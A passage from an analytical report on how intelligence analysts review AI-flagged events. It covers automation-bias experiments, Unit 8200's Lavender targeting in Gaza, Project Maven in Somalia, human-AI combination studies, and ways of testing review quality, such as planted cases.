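These percentages are shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rate was almost the same in both cases.

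Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Timing may also have mattered, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but not for everything else that distinguishes people admitted to a military academy. The study also gives the cadets' overall rate of changing answers as 14% in one place and 6.5% in another.

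The last row of the table is doubtful evidence that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519 rounds. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, so the study should have counted only about 260 rounds, but it counted 516.

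The count of rejections therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice. If cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, about 200 of the 229 "rejections" would be of this kind. The comparison of how often the two groups followed wrong advice is more trustworthy, because it counted participants only if they changed an answer.

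### Why the findings conflict

Horowitz and Kahn found that knowledge of AI affected reliance, but in the later West Point comparison it did not predict who followed wrong advice. That comparison tested only for a steady rise or fall with knowledge, so it could easily have missed a rise followed by a fall. It also covered only 870 rounds and measured mistakes instead of all changed answers.

The gap is larger between the cadets and the radiologists in the mammography experiment. Given wrong advice, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time, whereas cadets followed wrong advice in about one round in 12. Cadets are unlikely to have better judgement about aircraft than senior radiologists have about mammograms, so the difference probably comes from the way the advice was given and the task itself. The radiologists saw the AI's rating together with the image, after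 a run of correct ratings. Cadets committed to an answer first, then received advice that was right only half the time. They were also choosing between two answers by matching visible features, which is easier to check than a suspicious shadow in breast tissue.

The greater danger is probably that analysts will dismiss flags too readily when most are wrong, and rely too heavily on transcripts that are mostly right. Advising them to always trust the machine more, or always less, would be wrong for part of their work.

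### Judging before seeing the label

The low error rates in the aircraft experiments are encouraging for hiding the machine's label until the analyst has made a first judgement. But the experiments did not test whether hiding it helps, because every participant judged before seeing the advice. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the advice either before or after judging the same material.

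Such a test should also count how often people reject correct advice. An analyst who has recorded an answer may defend it, and Kahn and colleagues point out that confidence in a first answer can look the same as distrust of the AI. Judging first is therefore most suitable where analysts do well unaided, and least suitable for faint signals that software detects better than people. Between those extremes, the agency could send disagreements to someone else instead of asking the analyst to choose between the machine's answer and their own.

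### Making the case against a flag

Jovchevski and his co-authors propose "epistemic friction", meaning features that interrupt easy agreement with a machine. Reflection machines prompt users to reconsider their decision, and defeaters give them reasons to doubt the machine's recommendation. For a suspected courier's phone, the screen might require the analyst to name an innocent explanation for the overnight trips and state what evidence rules it out.

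The proposal rests on philosophical argument rather than experiment, but it has some indirect support. Romeo and Conti found that explanations of an AI's output often fail to improve decisions, and that both very technical and very simple ones can increase misplaced trust. They think greater effort at verification is more promising. Requiring an objection sends the analyst back to the evidence, rather than supplying reasons to agree as an explanation does.

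But the requirement could lead analysts to dismiss more real events if it applied to every flag. If 95% of flags are wrong, the analyst will nearly always find a good objection and may stop there. An agency could ask analysts to write the case against a flag before they confirm it, and the case for any flag that would be serious if true before they dismiss it. Analysts will soon learn to paste in a standard sentence unless someone reads what they write.

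None of this helps analysts catch events that the software did not flag. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested training about automation bias, it reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events that the system did not announce.

### A second reader who cannot see the first result

The two-person crews in that experiment worked together. A second reader who cannot see the first reader's verdict has less opportunity to rely on it. The benefit can be large if the two readers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a second, equally good analyst also reads the 1,000 flags for the rare radar in the earlier example, of which 50 are right.

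| Rule for confirming a flag | Real radars confirmed | False flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 45 | 48 |
| Both of two readers must agree | 41 | 2 |
| Either of two readers is enough | 50 | 93 |

Requiring both readers to agree removes nearly all the false findings but almost doubles the number of real radars missed, from five to between nine and ten. Accepting a flag when either reader confirms it does the reverse. A second reader is probably most useful for identifying the 99 or so flags on which the two disagree, so that a senior analyst can examine them.

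Reading every flag twice doubles the work. The agency could send the second reader only the 93 flags that the first confirmed, but this would miss any real radar the first had rejected. The second reader would also know that every flag had already been confirmed once. Mixing in some rejected flags would hide which ones the first reader had confirmed and catch a few mistaken rejections.

In practice, two readers' mistakes are usually related. Two linguists may mishear the same name on the same bad line, and two analysts trained by the same person may overlook the same things. The table therefore shows the most a second reader could contribute. An agency would get closer to that maximum by hiding the machine's label from both readers and each reader's verdict from the other.

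### Accountability and time

Officials often respond to a mistake by requiring someone to sign for later decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar measure by telling some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference to it. Pilots who personally felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious people, so the finding doesn't show that an agency can produce the same behaviour by requiring signatures.

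Pressure can also make analysts too cautious. The sailor on the carrier became reluctant to report anything firmly after one false alarm. If an agency holds analysts to account only for false reports, analysts can protect themselves by rejecting more flags. The agency also needs to review a sample of those rejections, and to treat a well-reasoned mistake differently from a failure to open a flag.

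Making a person responsible for the final decision does not guarantee safety. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. During a catapult launch, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 is supposed to keep both hands off the control stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Few flags in signals intelligence are reliable enough to justify that much deference, but Kahn's broader point still applies, because an approval step is useful only if the reviewer can improve on what the machine would do alone.

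Earlier research summarised by Romeo and Conti found that time pressure and mental overload increase reliance on automation. Requiring analysts to spend at least six minutes on each flag would stop them from approving flags in a few seconds, but the evidence for such minimums is only indirect, and an analyst can spend six minutes looking at a screen without checking anything.

Minimum checking times may be most useful for exposing a shortage of staff. If the earlier team of 20 receives twice as many flags as it has time for, managers can quietly let the average check fall from six minutes to three. With a six-minute minimum, half the flags would still be unopened at the end of the day, and managers could not ignore the backlog.

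It is also easy to blame automation bias for managers' decisions. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and his co-authors attribute these incidents to automation bias, while Horowitz and Kahn describe a more complicated series of human and machine failures, in which established practice favoured the automatic settings. Better-trained operators might have prevented the deaths, but only by going against their organisation's normal practice. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction about AI. If staff trust a system more than its accuracy justifies because they are following procedures, the fault lies with the people who wrote those procedures.

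## When review was cut short: Unit 8200 in Gaza

The fullest public account of procedures that left analysts little to do but approve what software had flagged comes from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the armed movement that ran Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. In the war that followed, Israeli officers used software called Lavender to pick people in Gaza to kill in air strikes. Lavender scored almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

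### Where the accounts come from

Yuval Abraham revealed the system in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its sister publication Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report relies on the same six people.

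About 14 months into the war, the Washington Post published its own investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The investigation drew on documents and more than a dozen sources, many of them anonymous. Readers can't tell whether any of Abraham's six officers also spoke to the Post, so the two accounts may agree partly because they share sources. The same doubt applies to *NAZA*, a documentary from September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film used 24 anonymous military and intelligence sources, but Abraham co-directed it, and it also draws on earlier reporting.

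The Israeli army denied using AI to incriminate anyone. It told +972 that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify each target. It went further in a statement quoted by ThePrint, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and uses only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

That is hard to reconcile with a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that such a system existed, but not of how officers reviewed its output once the war began.

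### The data behind each system

Lavender learned from the records of known operatives and then looked for people who resembled them, much as SKYNET had looked for phones that behaved like couriers' phones. Officers used it with several other systems.

| System | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Phone contacts, group chats, changes of phone or address, names in Hamas files | A score for each person |
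| The Gospel (Habsora) | Intercepted communications, satellite images, social networks | Locations of buildings, tunnels and rockets |
| Where's Daddy? | Movements of people already on the target list | An alert when a person enters the family home |
| Civilian estimates | Drone video, phones connected to nearby cell towers | The number of people likely to be in an area |

Several of the signs Lavender uses to flag people have innocent explanations and become common in war. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one source told +972 Magazine.

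### Twenty seconds or five hours

Before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry in the unit's target bank with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. Abraham's sources said the army had targeted only senior commanders for bombing in their homes, a few dozen names in all. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, and Lavender's list grew to as many as 37,000 people.

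A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described what remained of the check for junior militants. He listened for whether the person's voice was male or female, because the armed wings have no women. He said this took him about 20 seconds and that he "had zero added value as a human."

The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. This and B.'s account can both be true, because B. was describing a last check on junior people, while the Post's range also covers buildings. One of the Post's own sources also said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male. The army's account may be partly consistent with these, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers in practice reduce to a few seconds.

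The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Others said the army didn't approve general use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names were added to the tracking systems some weeks later. So nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 people received the 20-second check.

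The time needed to check all of them is easier to work out. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. The last column divides the work equally among all of these soldiers, which understates the time needed because not all of them vetted targets.

| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Share of each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
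| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | just over 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours, or 51 days of 12 hours |

At the pace of this war, analysts could not have spent five hours checking everybody on the list, but they might have been able to spend five hours on each target the army struck. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. At five hours each, that comes to about 2,140 hours of checking a day, or 268 people working eight-hour shifts. This estimate is crude, because many of those targets were buildings, some came from the old target bank, and analysts would also have spent time on people they rejected. Still, it suggests that a check far longer than 20 seconds was possible.

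B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, fifty checks would have taken him less than 17 minutes. Other duties presumably filled the rest of his shift, but the number of names alone did not force him to work that quickly, and the procedure did not require him to spend longer on each one.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 at which critics raised this problem in general terms. In Gaza, however, the number of strikes commanders wanted, not the software's speed, determined how many minutes remained for each check. "They really shouted at us," B. said of the pressure to supply more targets.

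### From two human sources to none

Lavender's predictions originally needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence. Two people told the Post that the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another of the Post's sources defended the reduction to one "because it's war", and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work".

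Arithmetic supports that distinction. Suppose that 33,300 of the 37,000 people really were militants and 3,700 were not. Suppose also that an independent human source would support 80% of the right flags and 16% of the wrong ones. (Only the 37,000 is a reported figure for people; the split assumes the 90% accuracy discussed below, and the two support rates are invented.)

| Supporting sources required | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted |
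|---|---|---|
| Two | 21,312 | 95 |
| One | 26,640 | 592 |
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 |

Going from two sources to one adds about 11 correct flags for each incorrect one, but dropping the last source adds only about two.

Listening for a male voice was a poor substitute for a full review. If four in five of the wrongly flagged people were men, the voice check would miss 2,960 of the 3,700 errors. It could not catch the error that B. considered the most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. B. said that person "will be bombed in his house with his family."

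### What 90% accuracy could mean

Before the army approved general use of the lists, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases.

Because the sample came from people already flagged, this figure estimates precision. It doesn't measure the miss rate, and it doesn't mean that Lavender wrongly flagged one Gazan in ten. If 3,700 flags were wrong in a population of 2.3 million, the false alarm rate was about 0.16%, about the same as that of SKYNET's first random forest. Lavender's precision could still be far higher than SKYNET's because Hamas members are much more common in Gaza than couriers were among Pakistan's phone users.

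The sample size matters a little. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 right, the true precision was probably between 86% and 93%, so the full list would have contained between about 2,600 and 5,200 wrong names. Three other problems could have made the true precision much lower.

It is unclear what counted as "right". Affiliation with Hamas covers more people than membership of its military wing, and Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the data scientists told +972 Magazine that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, and 60 of the 270 cases they judged correct were police officers or rescue workers, only 70% of the flags would have pointed to fighters.

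The threshold also changed. On days without enough high-scoring targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and when commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to fill with police and civil defence staff. A sample drawn at one threshold doesn't show how precise the list is at a lower one. For example, if 10,000 people scored above the original threshold with 90% precision, and a lower threshold added 27,000 more with 60% precision, precision for the whole list would be 68%. The list would contain 11,800 wrong names, instead of the 3,700 expected at 90% precision.

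Finally, the test measured whether Lavender had picked the right name, but a strike depended on who was holding the phone that night. That became harder to know each week of the war, as people fled, lost phones and lent them to relatives. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

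One officer explained the army's use of the 90% figure by saying that even if you didn't know the machine was right about a given person, "you know that statistically it's fine". The figure can be used to estimate how many mistakes a list contains, but it doesn't help find them, and the army had dropped the check meant to do that.

### Fewer linguists and unmarked findings

The unit had lost some of the people best placed to notice mistakes. Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, had argued in a book written under a pen name that within five years AI could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts. Three people told the Post that under Sariel and other leaders the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, according to one of them, 60% of staff worked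 in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic-language software misinterpreted important slang. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. One source asked whether anyone really wanted to hear about "every watermelon in Gaza". Flagging every mention would have given analysts more conversations than they could review, but a linguist who knew the speakers might have noticed when a man who had never sold fruit promised to deliver watermelons out of season.

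Commanders could not easily make up for the shortened review, because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. Analysts could click through to the underlying information, but commanders saw only the conclusion and might have counted two findings as independent when both came from models that used the same phone records. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, and he doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. To help those writers, a finding's origin would have had to be marked before the final report.

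Two former senior commanders blamed the emphasis on technology for part of the surprise on 7 October. Junior analysts had once been able to bypass their superiors and warn top commanders directly, a habit the two former commanders said had faded. An experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans to break through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

The analyst's case is strong evidence that the army handled warnings badly, and weaker evidence that AI was the reason. The unit had the crucial intelligence because a person had found it, and in the Gulf of Tonkin case, officials set aside inconvenient doubts without any such software. The critics were also speaking after a disaster, and some may have lost out in the reorganisation they criticised. Their account is plausible, but the army could still have failed to listen to the analyst even if it had kept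 its linguists and never built Lavender.

### Software, automation bias and policy

Some of the reported errors clearly began with software or its data. Lavender was more likely to flag rescue workers because its developers had trained it on rescue workers. Estimates of how many civilians were present had a similar weakness. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated occupancy by counting phones near a cell tower and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the estimate for a building was 25% or less, the screen showed green and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The count missed small children, who don't carry phones, and anyone whose phone had run out of power. If half the people still there had no working phone, a reading of 25% meant half the residents were at home.

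Automation bias is a limited explanation for the short reviews, because officers who accepted a name in 20 seconds were following instructions. Their superiors had told them in effect to treat Lavender's output as an order. B. did trust the system, and said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. The commanders who extended the 90% result to lower thresholds may also have trusted it too much. To establish automation bias, someone would have to show that officers with the freedom and time to check still accepted names that the evidence contradicted. The published accounts contain no such test.

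The army's policy on civilian deaths could account for far more deaths than errors in choosing targets. Two sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In 100 such strikes, 90% precision would mean that ten were aimed at the wrong person. A limit of 15 would permit up to 1,500 other deaths, even if Lavender never made a mistake. That figure is a maximum, and B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. But bombing targets at home, usually at night, and using unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones made their families more likely to be killed.

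The army replied that it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* rightly notes that Abraham's own sources described a collateral damage check before a strike. The existence of a check does not settle how high the limits were or how accurate the estimates were, which the newspaper itself calls the more consequential dispute.

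Policy and software are hard to separate completely, because the army could not have pursued tens of thousands of junior members one at a time by its old methods. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, puts the political demand first. He cites an account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told two days into the war that the army lacked 5,000 approved targets and answered, "I don't care about targets." Ben Daniel concludes that AI then supplied the means and an appearance of legality. But a government willing to bomb buildings without targets might have caused enormous destruction even without Lavender. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, likewise describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional, attributing it to human decisions.

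To determine how much Lavender added, researchers would need a record of which strikes began with its scores, who died in them, and what officers checked beforehand. The army has not published any such record.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Figures from before and after AI was introduced are available for Project Maven, an American programme, though they concern a different kind of data. Maven began by training software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that American forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017.

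According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded the following in the two years on either side of that date.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes and 19 to the higher rate. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but the earlier period had so few strikes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

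The rules had also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. Looser rules could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. Policy can strongly affect the number of strikes. Maven had been in Somalia for more than seven years when Trump loosened the rules again in 2025, and American forces carried out a record 124 strikes there that year, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*.

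The investigation concluded only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, although its advocates had said it would. Whether Maven increased the harm is hard to determine because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The blast killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake came afterwards, in judging who was inside it.

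Outsiders will find it harder to repeat the Somalia comparison for the current campaign because the command responsible stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. American forces had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 as of 3 December, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

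## Testing whether analysts and machine work well together

The Israeli army sampled Lavender's selections to see how often the software was right. It has published nothing on how often the reviewing officers noticed when the software was wrong. An agency needs that figure to know whether its review is useful. How often analysts agree with the software is much easier to count, but it doesn't show whether they catch its errors.

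### Why agreement proves nothing

Suppose software flags 1,000 calls, 900 of them correctly, and analysts accept 98% of the correct flags and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is right | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Flag is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

A high agreement rate doesn't show that analysts and software are both doing well. The analysts agreed with the software 96.2% of the time, but they accepted 80 wrong flags and rejected 18 right ones, leaving 98 errors. Accepting every flag unread would have left 100, so their 100 hours of review, at six minutes per flag, reduced the total by two.

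A much better or much worse review could produce the same 96.2%. The review would have left 62 errors if all 38 rejected flags had been wrong, and 138 if they had all been right.

The agreement rate to expect from good analysts also depends on how many of the flags are right. In the earlier example of the rare air-defence radar, only 5% of flags were right, and good analysts accepted about 93 in 1,000, an agreement rate of about 9%. If they had agreed with the software 96% of the time, they would have added many nonexistent radars to the agency's records.

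### Acceptance and correction

An agency should instead track how often analysts accept a flag when the machine is right (a) and how often they accept one when it is wrong (w). The correction rate is 1 − w, the share of wrong flags that analysts catch. If p is the precision of the flags:

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × w

errors per flag = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × w

Without review, the error rate would be 1 − p. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if:

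(1 − w) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

In the example, the left side is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 and the right side is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, so review barely helps. If engineers improve the software until 95% of its flags are correct, the right side rises to 19. Analysts with the same two rates would then catch 10 wrong flags and reject 19 correct ones, so review would add nine errors.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. In the rare-radar example, good analysts made about 53 errors: they missed 5 real radars and accepted about 48 false flags. Dismissing every flag without review would cause only 50 errors, but all 50 would be missed air-defence radars. The two rates should therefore stay separate until someone has decided how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

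### Comparing analyst, machine and both

To calculate either rate, the agency has to know which flags were right. It can build a collection of cases with known answers, such as radar recordings from ships that someone photographed at the time, or calls whose meaning came out later in captured documents. It can then use these cases to compare the accuracy of analysts alone, the software alone, and analysts using the software.

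Each analyst should judge half the cases with the machine's output and half without it. Other analysts should judge the same cases with the halves swapped, so that differences in analysts' skill and the cases' difficulty largely cancel out and nobody sees a case twice. The test must use cases the software wasn't trained on. Real events should be about as common in the test as in the live queue, because analysts who expect half the flags to be real will judge differently from analysts who expect one in 20.

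Even a careful comparison will probably overstate how well analysts and the machine perform. It relies on cases that someone was able to settle, so it will include too few of the ambiguous cases that analysts find hardest.

### What such comparisons have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early summary of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It combines 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

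On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both outcomes using the same experimental design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

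| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the person and the AI would both be wrong on about 12% of the reviews and 5% of the birds. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The people judging birds came close to that limit, but those judging reviews would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

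Part of the average loss may come from how it was measured. When people and AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in an experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. This can't explain the loss in cases like the hotel reviews, where people and AI scored 18 points apart.

A linguist checking machine transcripts of speakers they have followed for years is probably in the position of the people judging birds. An analyst with a year of the language who overrules a strong translation model may be closer to those judging hotel reviews. An agency can't tell from job titles which position each team is in, so it would have to measure each team separately.

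Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, as in most validation of flagged events. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments, it could be due to chance.

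Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, which include much of signals intelligence. For example, no team of analysts could have scored SKYNET's 55 million phones. Evaluators can still make a comparison with "people alone" at the checking stage by having analysts judge the same flagged phones without seeing the scores.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second review, in *AutoAnalysis*, that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The estimated loss is larger than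 in the first review, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it has grown.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The other 91% could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. An agency that only compares its analysts' performance before and after introducing new software can't tell either.

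The newer review found better results where people and AI divided the work. In signals intelligence, software could transcribe every call and a linguist could check only the names and slang, instead of both judging the whole call. Unlike the older review, it also found that people gained more when the AI's output came with an explanation. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

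AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested were probably weaker than those of late 2026.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the 2024 review and argues that researchers should pay explicit attention to how people learn. It also notes that combinations reliably do well when a statistical rule merges human and AI judgements made independently. An agency could try this by having analysts judge each event before they see the machine's label. The argument about learning is harder to apply in signals intelligence because analysts seldom find out whether they were right. Hiding cases with known answers among their ordinary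 work can provide some of that feedback.

### Planting known cases in the live queue

Analysts who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Airports avoid this problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. An intelligence agency can do the same by adding wrong flags to the live queue.

The number it needs depends on the precision it wants. For a correction rate c, estimated to within a margin e at 95% confidence:

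n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / e²

If c is about 20% and the margin is 10 percentage points, the test needs 62 planted wrong flags (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² = 61.5, rounded up). With a margin of 5 points, it needs 246.

Each analyst in the earlier team of 20 checks 60 flags a day. If one flag in 20 is planted, the team will judge 62 planted flags in just over a day, while a single analyst would need 21 working days to judge that many. The agency would need another 62 planted flags for each kind of mistake it wanted to measure separately. Checking planted flags takes 5% of the team's time for as long as the planting continues.

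The test also needs correct flags, to measure how many of them analysts reject. Estimating a 98% acceptance rate to within two percentage points takes about 189 correct flags. In the example of 1,000 calls, the samples of wrong and correct flags together would put the benefit of review at two fewer errors, plus or minus about 20. Samples of this size can distinguish a review that catches 20% of wrong flags from one that catches 60%, but they can't show whether the review that catches 20% removes more errors than it adds.

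Some planted test cases are easy to make. A tester can change one important word in a transcript without changing the recording, or label a recording of a common radar as a rare one. A suspected courier's phone is much harder to fake, because an analyst who looks up the number will find no history. Inventing a history would put false records into databases that other analysts rely on. Replaying an old flag that has already been resolved is safer, though someone on the team may remember it.

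The system has to withdraw each planted case as soon as the analyst decides, before the case can reach a report or the training data. This is vital when flags go forward unless the analyst vetoes them, because a planted wrong flag that the analyst misses would otherwise proceed to the next action.

Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue. If 10% of ordinary transcripts are wrong and testers make 5% of the queue planted errors, analysts will find errors in 14.5% of transcripts. They may become more watchful, which is welcome, but the test will then overstate how often they correct errors in a queue without planted cases. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake that the testers thought of, and a new model may make others.

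### Reviewing a sample again

A blind second review can uncover mistakes that nobody thought to plant as tests. An analyst judges a sample of finished cases from scratch, without seeing the machine's label or the first verdict. This review helps estimate how many errors the ordinary process lets through, whereas the second reader described earlier catches errors before a report goes out.

A plain random sample wastes effort because it includes few rejections. Analysts rejected only 38 of the 1,000 calls in the example, so a random 100 would include about four. It is better to review all 38 rejections and a random 200 of the 962 accepted flags, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

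The estimate will be too low unless the second analyst catches every wrong acceptance. About 17 of the 200 accepted flags would be wrong. If the second analyst recognises 60% of them, or about ten, the agency would estimate 48 wrong acceptances in total when the true number is 80. An agency can adjust for this if it has measured the second analyst's correction rate with planted cases. The adjustment doesn't cover mistakes that every analyst makes, and only corroboration from outside the team would expose those, such as when nobody on the team knows a slang word.

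### Checking times, override rates and model updates

The agency can collect some warning signs every day without knowing any right answers, such as the time analysts spend on each event. An analyst who approves the transcript of a 12-minute call after 90 seconds can't have listened to all of it. Unit 8200's 20-second checks would have stood out in a log of these times, although the commanders there already knew about them.

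Another measure is the override rate, the share of flags that analysts reject. In the example of 1,000 calls it is 3.8%. Suppose it falls to 2.9% after a model update. That could happen because the new model is right 95% of the time and the analysts work exactly as before, or because the model hasn't improved and the analysts now catch 11% of its mistakes instead of 20%. A change in the override rate is a reason to plant more cases, but it doesn't show what caused it.

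Each model update needs its own test, because analysts get used to how one version behaves and the next behaves differently. Before release, engineers can run the new version on the collection of settled cases, as long as those cases weren't in its training data. They should check which results changed as well as the total score. A model that corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones is better on average, but analysts who knew how to spot the old mistakes have no experience with the new ones. Planting more cases in the first weeks after release would show how quickly analysts adapt.

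All these tests start from flagged events. The miss rate still has to come from sampling unflagged material.

### What British overseers look at

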